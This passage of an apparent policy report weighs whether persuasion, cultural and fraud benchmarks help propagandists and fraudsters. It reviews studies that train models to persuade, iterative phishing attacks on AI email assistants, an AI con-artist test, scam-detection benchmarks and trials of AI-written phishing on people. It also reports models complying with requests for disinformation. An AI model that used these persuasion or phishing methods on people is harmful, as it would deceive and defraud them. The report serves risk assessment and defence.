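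Before fine-tuning, Vicuna, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, did no better than guessing (50%) at picking the more popular of two tweets. After fine-tuning, it picked correctly 77% of the time for companies it had not seen in training. GPT-4o, given ten examples, scored 62%.

The evidence that training helps a model write popular tweets is weaker. Singh and colleagues had another model judge competing versions of a tweet and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On average, the trained Vicuna scored 1293, GPT-4o 1251 and the original Vicuna 877. The trained Vicuna's 42-point lead over GPT-4o is small, equivalent to winning about 56% of the time. The researchers had trained the judge by the same method, on data that included the test tweets, so it may have rated the trained Vicuna higher partly because both had learned the same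 patterns.

In this study, users of a company's writing app voted on captions that an AI system had written for them, and the models then had to predict the votes. The best version of the trained Vicuna was right 63% of the time and GPT-4o 65%. The study did not measure whether the text changed readers' opinions or whether the rewritten tweets would have drawn more likes, and a like for a company's tweet is in any case weak evidence that someone has changed their mind.

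Singh and colleagues also tested whether learning from tweets helps with political argument. Like Finke, they asked the models to predict a reader's final rating in Anthropic's dataset from the initial rating and the argument. The trained Vicuna's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the real ratings, against 0.07 for the original Vicuna and 0.51 for GPT-4o. This improvement may not reflect a large transfer from marketing to debate, because most of Anthropic's readers barely changed their ratings, so a model that simply repeated the initial rating would probably have done well too. Singh and colleagues do not report that comparison.

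Adapting a message to another audience was harder. On that task, training raised Vicuna's Elo rating from 898 to at most 1185, still below GPT-4o's 1241. By this measure, a propagandist rewriting a message for another country would have done better to use GPT-4o without this training.

### Practice against simulated readers

A developer can train a model to persuade without using human arguments if the model can practise on a simulated reader. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models this way, using claims from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The persuading model argued for a claim to a second language model that initially disagreed, and received a reward when the second model's stated agreement rose.

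ToMAP gives the persuader two aids. Before arguing, the persuader lists objections that the opponent might raise. A separate predictor then estimates, from the conversation so far, how much the opponent agrees with each objection, so the persuader can concentrate on the ones that matter most to the opponent. The aids did little for models that had not been trained with them, so the improvement came from combining them with reinforcement learning.

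Han, Liu and You measured how much the opponent's agreement rose, as a percentage of the scale, and averaged the results over three opponents and three collections of claims, one of them Anthropic's.

| Persuading model | Before training | After imitating successful conversations | After reinforcement learning | With the ToMAP aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 11.8 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
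| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 12.4 | 12.7 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

Both small models overtook GPT-4o, which scored 12.5 without training. As in the British experiment, imitation had very little effect, although here the audience members were language models.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, took a similar approach but based it on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion. In this theory, a sender decides what information to reveal and a receiver updates its beliefs rationally, knowing what the sender wants. The sender cannot simply push the receiver's beliefs in one direction. If μ₀ is the receiver's belief beforehand and μ its belief after a message, the average of μ over all the messages that the sender might send must equal μ₀. The sender can still gain by choosing what to reveal, because a small change in belief may be enough to change the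 receiver's decision. If v̂(μ) is the value to the sender of the decision that the receiver makes with belief μ, the sender's gain is

v̂(μ) − v̂(μ₀).

Cheng and You used this as a training reward. They drew about 2,700 examples from four public collections of claims and debates, including Anthropic's dataset, and trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against another Llama model, the receiver, which stated its position on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised the gain over three rounds of argument from 0.21 points to 0.38, but the gain from a single message rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. Larger models did better over three rounds without this training. GPT-4o gained 0.62 points and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, gained 1.27, so anyone able to run DeepSeek-R1 would have had little reason to train the small model.

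Both studies used people only to check the simulated readers. Human experts read 100 of the ToMAP conversations and judged what the opponent now believed. Their judgments matched the opponent's own statement 78% of the time. In Cheng and You's study, 45 people read 149 conversations and assessed whether the receiver had changed its position reasonably. These checks show that people can follow a simulated reader's reactions, but not that the same arguments would have persuaded the people reading them.

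Han, Liu and You needed only a list of claims and a simulated opponent, so withholding human arguments and ratings would not have stopped them. But it is unknown whether their method produces a model that persuades people, so the evidence on partial release is incomplete.

| Study | Training material | Audience in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Anthropic's arguments and ratings | 835 people | Gain from the arguments, none measurable from the ratings |
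| Hackenburg and colleagues | Their own conversations with participants | 27,605 people in the main training experiment | Gain from selection, none measurable from imitation |
| Singh and colleagues | Pairs of company tweets | A model trained as judge | Slightly better than GPT-4o at rewriting tweets |
| Han, Liu and You | Claims from Reddit and a simulated opponent | Language models | Large gain from practice, little from imitation |
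| Cheng and You | Four public collections and a simulated receiver | Language models | Small gain, well below larger models |

### Better persuasion or only a better score

Researchers can test whether a model has become more persuasive, or has only learned the test's topics and the grader's preferences, by checking whether its improvement remains when the topics and audience change.

A strength of the small study with Anthropic's data is that the model had not memorised the test. The ten test questions came from a different research project, and most have little to do with Anthropic's topics. The readers were also new.

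The British experiment tested the reward model on new people, but the issues came from the same pool as its training conversations. It is unclear how well the model would choose replies on an unfamiliar issue. This may not matter much for misuse, because someone running an influence operation usually has a fixed message and could collect training conversations about it.

Han, Liu and You trained their persuaders against one simulated reader and tested them against two others, and the gains did not always carry over. Against Llama 3.1, reinforcement learning alone raised the Qwen persuader's average score from 5.4 to 12.9, a slightly larger gain than against the reader it trained with. Against Microsoft's Phi-4, reinforcement learning alone lowered the same persuader's score from 21.5 to 16.2; with the ToMAP aids, it scored 22.0. The Llama persuader's score against Phi-4 rose from 19.2 to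 28.6, and to 30.4 with the aids.

Cheng and You found that their trained model also became more persuasive to two receivers (simulated readers) it had not practised on. But the choice of receiver mattered much more than the training. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved one receiver by 0.23 points and another by 1.48. Because the same persuader's measured effect can differ sixfold between receivers, a gain of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence about its effect on people.

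If a company trains a model on a published persuasion benchmark, evaluators can no longer tell whether a higher score means the model is more persuasive. That is a reason to keep a private test set even when the risk of misuse is small.

The starting model also affects how much a misuser could gain. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained their 2.32 points with Llama models that had received only basic training in conversation. With models that AI companies had fully trained for public use, selection added only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models produce more uniform replies, which leaves less to choose from. A misuser would normally download the fully trained version of an open-weight model, so the smaller figure may be closer to what they could expect. The open-weight models trained in the five studies date from 2024 or earlier, and those available in late 2026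 are considerably more capable. About 1,300 arguments from 2024 would probably add little to these newer models, but a large new set of conversations with recorded changes of opinion might still help.

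## Does cultural tailoring make persuasion stronger?

The two training studies that measured people's opinions recruited participants in the United Kingdom and the United States. People running an influence operation, a coordinated and usually concealed effort to shift opinion in a target population, may instead want to reach voters in Brazil or in one province of Indonesia. A cultural benchmark would help them only if tailoring a message to the local culture makes it more persuasive and their model could not already tailor it.

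Discussions of this risk often fail to distinguish three abilities. Fluency is writing a language correctly and idiomatically. Personalisation is adapting a message to facts about one individual, such as their age or stated opinions. Cultural tailoring is adapting a message to the language, norms, references and grievances of a group or place. A message in faultless Portuguese can still sound foreign to a Brazilian if it cites an American law. A message can also be tailored to Brazil without using any facts about the individual reader.

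### Fluency

Models still adapt text better in English than in many other languages. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) tested how well models tailor text to social groups and social media platforms in ten Slavic, Germanic and Uralic languages of Central Europe, and found a very large gap between English and the rest. Low scores may reflect clumsy grammar as well as a poor understanding of the audience, because the result does not separate fluency from tailoring.

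For widely spoken languages, fluency was a smaller obstacle even for older models. *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on writing in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. All eight could produce coherent text in all four languages, although four officially supported only English. But human annotators marked 79 of 424 sampled texts as incomplete, nonsensical or in the wrong language. Current models are considerably better.

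Cultural benchmarks written in English would do little to close the remaining gap. The questions in ScopeBench and in the tests by Al Nazi and colleagues and by Arif and colleagues are all in English, so a model trained on them would learn about other countries' customs but not their languages.

### Personalisation

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personalisation works. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received details about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time (81.2% higher odds than in an even contest).

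This figure compares a personalised model with people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, although it is often read that way. GPT-4 without the personal details did not do significantly better than people. That suggests the details helped, but a direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 would be stronger evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues made such a comparison in their much larger British study and found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

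By contrast, a 2024 study by Gabriel and colleagues, cited by Leite and colleagues, found that false headlines tailored to people's demographics and beliefs were often more convincing than generic ones. A headline has no room for the facts and evidence that made long conversations persuasive, so a familiar reference may matter more in a headline. On present evidence, personalisation probably adds a little to a good argument and possibly more to a very short message.

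A cultural benchmark contributes almost nothing to personalisation, because personalising a message requires information about its recipient, which benchmarks do not contain.

### What models write for a named audience

Leite and colleagues study something closer to cultural tailoring, although they call it personalisation. They asked the models for articles supporting 324 false stories, such as the claim that people die after being vaccinated against COVID-19. Some requests specified no audience, while others included one of 150 profiles, each describing a group of readers by country, generation and political orientation.

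The table gives the share of texts in which the model presented the false story with no refusal or warning.

| Language | No audience named | Audience named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| Portuguese | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| Russian | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Hindi | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| All four | 78.2% | 82.2% |

Naming an audience weakened the models' safeguards slightly in English and hardly at all in Hindi. The choice of model mattered far more. With an audience named, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about half the time and Grok-2 almost always.

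It is less clear how well the models tailored what they wrote. According to an automatic classifier, the Grok and GPT models adapted the text to all three attributes in more than 80% of cases. But human annotators read a sample of 270 compliant texts from all eight models and judged only 120 to be tailored. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.48 for Portuguese and 0.10 for Hindi, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If fluent readers cannot agree on whether a text addresses a particular Indian audience, the tailoring may be too weak to change many minds.

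Some of the tailoring is crude. In one example, written for an older right-wing American, the invented vaccine victim is a retired Marine from Texas. A model can produce that kind of detail from stereotypes learned in training. Leite and colleagues found that the tailored texts used more persuasion techniques and named more people and places, but these counts do not measure whether readers believed the stories.

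Many tests change a request's language and cultural setting together, so researchers cannot tell which of the two affected the model. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute built the benchmark, which contains 1,235 harmful requests, including 100 about disinformation and inciting riots and 135 about fraud, counterfeiting and impersonation. Native Korean speakers helped produce four versions of each of the 670 requests tied to a particular place, pairing English or Korean text with American or Korean institutions. The researchers scored the answers of 14 models from 0 to 100 for harmful content.

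Switching the requests to Korean lowered the average score by about 10 points, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. The researchers had expected Korean details to get past safeguards built around American examples. One likely reason for the lower scores is that testers had refined the wording of the requests against American models, and the wording lost some of its effect in translation.

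The researchers therefore repeated the test with short, plain requests, and models complied with only 9.6% of them on average. Five closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 points on average, but five general-purpose open-weight models complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. Some models therefore have weaker safeguards outside English, but this is not a general rule. The weakness matters least for people who run an open-weight model themselves, since they can remove its safeguards anyway.

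### Trials on people outside Britain and the United States

*ROK-FORTRESS* and the study of false stories both measure what models will write, but finding out whether the text persuades anyone requires asking readers. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and the conversations shifted their preferences in all three countries. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, which fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain.

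AI can therefore persuade audiences outside Britain and the United States. But Polish and American voters differ in their parties, candidates and political situation as well as their culture, so comparing the two countries cannot show how much cultural fit contributed to the persuasion.

Researchers could isolate the effect of cultural fit by borrowing the design of *ROK-FORTRESS*. They would write several versions of one argument, changing only the language or only the local references, and randomly assign people in one country to read one of them. If the version with local examples changed more minds than an equally fluent and detailed version without them, the tailoring itself would have made the argument more persuasive. Neither Lin and colleagues nor the British and American studies made this comparison.

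Indirect evidence gives some reason to expect cultural tailoring to have a modest effect. In the large trials, most of the persuasive effect came from information, and personalisation added little. Marketing data is no more encouraging for propagandists. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of tweets for different audiences, but it was still worse at adapting them than GPT-4o, which did not have that training.

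On the other hand, Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that people are easier to persuade on questions they have thought about less. If so, a propagandist would gain more by picking the right local dispute than by getting local manners right. Cultural benchmarks mostly cover manners, so they would help a propagandist less than information about local disputes would.

### What cultural benchmarks hold

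ScopeBench, by Liang and colleagues, contains 2,348 norms from 49 countries and 975 meant to apply everywhere. The local norms include not sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which in China recalls funeral rites, and the universal norms include the ban on torture. Researchers living in the countries supplied some of the local norms from their own experience, and the team kept a norm only if at least two of three annotators agreed on its label.

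ScopeBench also includes 5,671 plausible but false statements written by GPT-5.5. They present a local custom as a duty for everyone, assign it to a neighbouring country, or present a universal protection as local. Excluding one model that systematically refused the task, the models accepted these statements or responded with more wrong guidance between 29% and 51% of the time. The rate was highest, at 44% to 87%, for statements that presented a universal protection as local.

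The test by Al Nazi and colleagues is about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Its questions about 394 images of social scenes cover mistaken beliefs, hints, irony and breaches of etiquette. This ability sounds useful to a manipulator, and the researchers warn of social engineering and of surveillance that exploits cultural vulnerabilities.

However, the items would teach those skills poorly. Reviewers removed demeaning depictions, so the correct answer tends to be the most pleasant one, and a model can often guess it without the image. On one group of questions, Qwen2-VL, a small open-weight model, scored 93.5% without the images and 93.6% with them. A model trained on these items would partly learn to choose the flattering description.

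Arif and colleagues built the CultureLens benchmark from true and false norms for 75 countries. About a third of its records also state a value behind the behaviour, such as avoiding offence. A language model wrote the records from the Cultural Atlas, a public website that describes each country's customs, so anyone could already read the underlying information. *CultureForest* (2026) draws on the same website for 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions. Its eight subjects are etiquette, naming, communication, business culture, greetings, important dates, religion and family.

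These subjects cover how people are expected to behave, such as the rules for accepting a gift. They do not include which officials a community distrusts, which land dispute divides it or which rumour is going round, though this information would be more useful to someone writing misinformation for that community.

### Would the items teach a model to mislead?

A propagandist could fine-tune an open-weight model on the true norms in CultureLens. The model would learn, for example, that an Indonesian host puts a present aside to open later, so an invented story about a birthday party in Jakarta would be less likely to contain a mistake that exposes the writer. Arif and colleagues obtained modest gains from such training, which suggests that this step would work to some extent.

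Leading models rarely make such mistakes, though. In *CultureForest*, models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly broke a relevant norm in fewer than 1% of their free-text answers. They more often ignored the norm and stayed neutral, in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. A neutral message may sound bland, but it does not reveal that its author is foreign.

The propagandist can also look up a local custom and state it in the prompt, which is easier than training a model. When Arif and colleagues named only the country, between 58% and 75% of the models' advice matched the documented norm. When they also stated the norm in the prompt, the figure rose to between 93% and 96%, a much larger improvement than fine-tuning produced. A benchmark saves the propagandist some of the reading needed to find a custom, as does the Cultural Atlas.

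A culturally correct message would still have to convince people, and the true norms do not help with that. Their reference answers show what is appropriate in a situation, so a model that learns to match them becomes more tactful. No item rewards it for convincing anyone of something false.

A model trained to repeat the deliberately false norms in CultureLens would give bad advice about customs, which could embarrass travellers or spread stereotypes, but it would not get better at lying about vaccines or elections. The deliberately false statements in ScopeBench are closer to real propaganda, since governments sometimes dismiss human rights as a foreign custom, and the models were most likely to accept claims of that type. Liang and colleagues' decision to publish these statements still seems reasonable, because a commercial model wrote them and could write more, and because they come with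 no ratings of how convincing people find them.

Cultural knowledge may be more useful for impersonation. A fraudster posing as a manager has to use the right form of address and show the right degree of deference, because one slip can make an employee suspicious. Cultural knowledge can help avoid that suspicion, but the fraudster still has to give the employee a reason to pay.

The assessment would change if a cultural benchmark also contained persuasive messages and local readers' reactions to them, because it would then be a persuasion dataset, whatever it was called. For example, a file showing which of several arguments changed the minds of 2,000 people in rural Java would combine local knowledge with human judgements, and neither a public website nor a strong model could easily replace it.

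### What the same data does for the people it describes

Cultural benchmarks have measured how unevenly models serve different countries, and developers can't correct these failings without such measurements. When Arif and colleagues left the country out of the prompt, the models' advice matched local norms 22 to 26 points more often for five English-speaking countries, including the United States and Australia, than for the others. Naming the country reduced the difference to between 7 and 9 points. In the hardest part of *CultureForest*, even the most consistent model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 points higher for its best country or region than for its worst, on a scale from −100 to 100. Lee and colleagues found that some models refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in the Korean versions.

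The false norms are also useful for protection. When Arif and colleagues trained models only on correct advice about each country, the models became worse at rejecting a false norm in the prompt. The share of answers that stayed correct fell from 17% to 6% for Llama, from 17% to 4% for Gemma and from 41% to 15% for Qwen. Adding examples in which the model corrects a false norm raised the share to between 85% and 92%, and it was just as high for countries outside the training data. However, the models then followed true norms somewhat less often. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may contradict people who describe a real custom of their own community.

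Fact-checkers and moderators need tailored text too. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* found that models were slightly better at tailoring messages against disinformation than messages supporting it, and that their safeguards interfered less often with the messages against it. Leite and colleagues cite a system by Proma and colleagues (2025) that adapts corrections of political misinformation to the reader's demographics and personality, with evidence that this can make the corrections more effective. Leite and colleagues also offer their own 1.6 million texts for building detectors, but only to researchers who apply, because the collection is largely finished disinformation.

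For ordinary cultural items, the evidence of benefit is more direct than the evidence of harm. Researchers have measured better advice and stronger resistance to false claims in models' answers, though not in users' experience. The harm depends on cultural fit making messages more persuasive, an effect that the trials discussed here did not isolate. Local data is probably most useful where general models are weakest, both to a health service trying to reach people there and to a foreign propagandist with no local staff. But the health service has to be right about many customs in thousands of conversations, while the propagandist may need only a few details for one message and can pay a local person to supply them.

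## Fraud and social engineering benchmarks

Fraud succeeds when the victim sends money, clicks a link or reveals a password, whereas persuasion studies measure changes in attitude. The fraudster needs this to happen only once, so it does not matter if the victim regrets it an hour later. A program can count payments and clicks without human judges, which makes fraud tests easier to automate than persuasion tests. But researchers cannot defraud real people to test a model, so many use a second model as the victim.

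### MakeMePay

In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the model under test plays a con artist. A second model, the mark, has $100 of imaginary money that it may give away. OpenAI included the test in its 2025 safety report on the o3-mini model, and the LLM Persuasion Safety Hub lists the code as public. Inspect Evals' *Make Me Pay* is a public adaptation that works with other developers' models, and its maintainers were still updating it in February 2026. By default it runs 20 conversations of up to 15 turns. It reports how often the mark gave anything and how much it gave in total.

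The score depends heavily on the mark's instructions, which come in three versions. The default mark is told to be careful with money. The guarded mark is told that the other party will try to deceive it and that it must not pay for any reason, while the generous mark is told that it wants to give the money away as soon as possible. A con artist can therefore score well against the generous mark without persuading it of anything. The adaptation leaves out the original's count of how often either model stepped out of its role, so users have to read the conversations to find payments caused by these lapses.

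MakeMePay needs no outside data, so it contains no successful scams to imitate and no record of how people responded to them. Someone misusing it would train their own open-weight model to play the con artist, with the payments as its reward. Withdrawing MakeMePay would do little to hinder them, because they could build a similar game from little more than instructions for two models and a counter.

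### Practice against a simulated victim

Practice of this kind can work very well when the victim is a model. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) studied phishing against AI assistants that handle email. Phishing uses deceptive messages to get recipients to click a link or disclose information. One model wrote the emails from a set of instructions, and another revised the instructions after seeing how the assistant had responded. The system kept a revision only if the assistant then did worse, and no model's parameters changed.

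All six assistants initially caught every phishing email the researchers sampled from public collections. The researchers then scored each assistant's susceptibility to newly written emails. Qwen3.7-Plus's score rose from 0.12 to 0.95 after the instructions improved. Three other assistants also did much worse, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little. In a test of nine assistants, four caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

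The public collections of old phishing emails were useless against these assistants. The attacks improved because the attacker could test them on a target that responded and score the results. A fraudster can do the same without a benchmark by subscribing to a commercial model and writing their own scoring rule.

Someone who practices attacking an AI assistant may be practicing on the same product they would target in a real attack, so the skill can carry over directly. Researchers now also test assistants that can spend money. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) measures the average amount an agent loses per task. In one of its sets of tasks, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 8.9% of the time. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) uses an attacking model that adapts to the agent's replies.

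### Why the skill may not carry over to people

Models and people fall for different things. How easily a model is deceived can depend on a few lines of instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that AI email agents failed more than 97% of the time under instructions chosen to weaken them, while people fail about 9% to 20% of the time in controlled phishing exercises. An attacker that practises on a model may learn to exploit weaknesses that people do not share. A simulated victim also faces no financial pressure and has no relative or bank clerk to ask for advice.

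*Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) describes phishing messages that improved over repeated rounds against a model playing the victim, but calls their effect on real people uncertain. ToMAP's training against simulated listeners has the same limitation.

*A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* (2026) describes two projects that try to make simulated victims more realistic. SE-VSim gives its victims different personality traits. The builders of Bot Wars checked 3,200 generated phone-scam dialogues against 179 hours of human scam-baiting, in which people pretend to be victims to waste a scammer's time. This is a useful check on how the dialogue sounds, but scam-baiters already know the caller is lying, and they will not pay.

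Automatic scoring can also go wrong. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), one model tried to defraud another in English and Chinese, then reported whether it had succeeded. Two annotators read every dialogue and corrected the reported outcome where necessary. A trainer who skipped this step could end up rewarding a model for claiming success. The corrected labels would help someone select the successful dialogues for training.

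### A test of the defender

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested whether a model can protect someone who may be dealing with a scammer. Their benchmark contains 300 conversations between a renter and a housing contact, based on 20 rental situations. In 60 of them, everything is in order. The other 240 each have one of four faults:

- The contact is not who they claim to be, or has no authority to act for the landlord or agency.
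- The contact may be genuine but has no control over this particular property.
- There is too little independent evidence to tell whether the renter can safely proceed.
- The contact and the property are genuine, but the renter is told to pay or send documents through an unauthorised channel.

Each version comes in three tones: openly suspicious, neutral and professional. The defending model reads the conversation in up to five stages, and at each one it chooses to continue, verify, warn or stop, and identifies the suspected fault. The contact's messages are fixed, so the scammer never adapts to the defence. Although the paper's title refers to AI-generated social engineering, a program assembled the conversations from prepared plans without using a language model.

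| Defending model | Intervened in scams | Named the right fault when it first intervened (share of all scams) | Intervened in genuine conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

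None of the five models endorsed a harmful request, so a test that checked only for this would have given them all a perfect score, even though Qwen2.5 never warned the renter. The stronger models had the most trouble with conversations in which the contact had no control over the property. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 51 of these 60 conversations but named this fault in only 16. Tone affected some models more than others. Llama 3.1 intervened in 32.5% of the openly suspicious scams and 17.5% of the neutral ones, though the underlying facts were the same.

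The good results only partly carried over to a smaller test of 100 job-search conversations, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 96.2% of the scams but also in 85% of the genuine conversations. Users who received that many false alarms might soon ignore them. Four of the five models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to the best defence now available.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is dual-use because it contains examples of persuasive communication, manipulated procedures and diverted payments. All the people, companies, properties and web addresses are fictional. The researchers plan to release the conversations, correct answers, construction plans, defenders' instructions and scoring code after a review of dual-use risks, and to publish the models' results only in aggregate. They say nobody should combine the material with real contact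 details, payment accounts or property listings, but describe no way to enforce this.

The conversations would be weak training material for a fraudster. The researchers never tried them on real renters, so the files contain no evidence of which ones would work. The scoring also rewards protection, although a misuser could reverse it to find the scams that a defending model misses. That would be more useful if the misuser added an attacking model that writes new messages and tries them against the defender. For defenders, the benchmark has already exposed specific failures, such as missed warnings and false alarms. On balance, the case for releasing it is strong.

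### Trials on people

Five trials measured whether people clicked on AI-written phishing emails or complied with an AI posing as a friend. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports the earliest. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, tested spear phishing, in which each email is tailored to its recipient. That trial had been done by 2024, when the preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reported the same click rates.

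Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent phishing emails to older volunteers in California. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger phishing trial on staff at a German university. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance scams, in which a fraudster builds a relationship before asking for money. Their participants chatted for a week with two partners, one of them secretly an AI. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app.

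| Trial | People | Model | Success with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | Prompted | 30–44% clicked | 69–79% for emails written by hand to expert rules |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | Prompted | 54% clicked | 54% for human experts, 12% for control emails |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | Prompted | 11% clicked at least once | None |
| Gressel and colleagues | 22 | Prompted | 46% complied | 18% for human partners |
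| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | Fine-tuned on the researchers' own synthetic examples | 10.0% clicked on personalised emails | 24.2% for emails personalised by a researcher, about 4% for generic emails |

The click rates are not comparable across trials. The German staff knew a phishing exercise was coming, and many had been through earlier ones. Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people among four groups, so the 54% click rate they measured could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The older volunteers received 268 emails in total, 12 of which succeeded, and they knew they were in a study about email.

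The romance trial had only 22 people, so 46% is ten of them and 18% is four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle app, which may explain part of the difference. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, whereas real scammers often have months of practice. The trial shows that a prompted model can win people's trust over a week, but it is weak evidence that a model does so better than a professional.

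The German trial is the most informative, but its headline result needs adjusting. Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but staff with no public information online received only generic emails, so the groups differed in more than the email. Among staff who did have public information, 330 of 3,177 personalised emails led to a click (10.4%), compared with 32 of 547 delivered generic emails (5.9%). Personalisation therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, which is still a substantial effect.

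None of the five trials used a model trained on a published fraud benchmark, so none measured what releasing such a benchmark would add. Four show that people fall for text from models that the researchers had only prompted. In the German trial, the researchers first trained the model that wrote the personalised emails on invented profiles and matching emails, to make its output more consistent in form. GPT-4o had written all of this training material. No group received emails from the same model without this training, so the trial cannot show whether the training made the emails more effective.

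A senior researcher with seven minutes per recipient and the same public information got more than twice as many clicks as the model. Training on emails that worked on real recipients might close some of that gap, much as recorded conversations helped Hackenburg and colleagues select persuasive replies, but no trial has tested this.

Czybik and colleagues offer their code only to official security institutions and academic collaborators. Gressel and colleagues withheld the code and instructions for their chat agent, but released 250 synthetic romance-scam conversations and the code that generated them. When they tested content filters on these conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 correctly identified none of the romance scams, which look like friendly chat until someone asks for money, though it flagged 97.6% of comparable tax scams. Other developers can use the conversations to look for a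 better filter. They would help a fraudster less, because GPT-4.1 wrote them and nobody has shown that they work on people.

### Where the local detail comes from

A scam aimed at a particular place has to name the right bank or agency and address the victim correctly. In the German trial, Czybik and colleagues gathered such details by searching the web for each person's email address and having models summarise the first five results. They found public information for 4,010 of the 7,741 staff. The whole process cost about three cents per email.

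*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) drew on public social media instead. Participants rated its AI-written emails as less suspicious when the personalisation was stronger (a rank correlation of −0.49) and when the sender seemed more credible (−0.44). These correlations are based on ratings rather than clicks. In the German trial, having more public information about a target did not always make the emails more effective. Staff with the most public information clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, compared with more than 12% for those with less. The emails to the first group kept fewer specific details, apparently because the model removed them when paraphrasing.

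The two contrasting benchmarks contain almost none of this local detail. MakeMePay names no bank or agency, and the organisations in the housing conversations are invented. Even a benchmark with real names would soon go out of date, while a bank's website shows its current services and contact details. Cultural benchmarks may include forms of address, but these are as easy to look up as other customs.

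None of the five trials isolated the effect of a local institution or form of address. They also took place where English or German was the working language, so they provide little evidence about fraud in languages that models handle less well. In those languages, as with local persuasion data, a collection of real scam messages with records of who responded could be much more useful to a fraudster.

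## What propagandists and fraudsters already have without benchmarks

Supporters of publication argue that propagandists and fraudsters have little use for a benchmark, because commercial models and their own records already give them most of what they need. This depends on whether ordinary models comply with simple requests for persuasive content, and on how persuasive that content is.

### How persuasive models are without special training

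*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people who had a record of persuading others. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The models were instructed to persuade by supplying information, but had no training for the task.

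The human side included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. It also included 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table gives each group's effect in points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
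|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and reread their old conversations alongside a record of how much each had changed the listener's view. The coached debaters reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI, and their improvement could have been due to chance. These experts gained little from seeing how persuasive each conversation had been, though a model trained on thousands of such labelled conversations might gain more.

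The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, persuaded more, and the number of accurate claims predicted the results less well than the total number. Any subscriber to a commercial model gets this advantage without training data.

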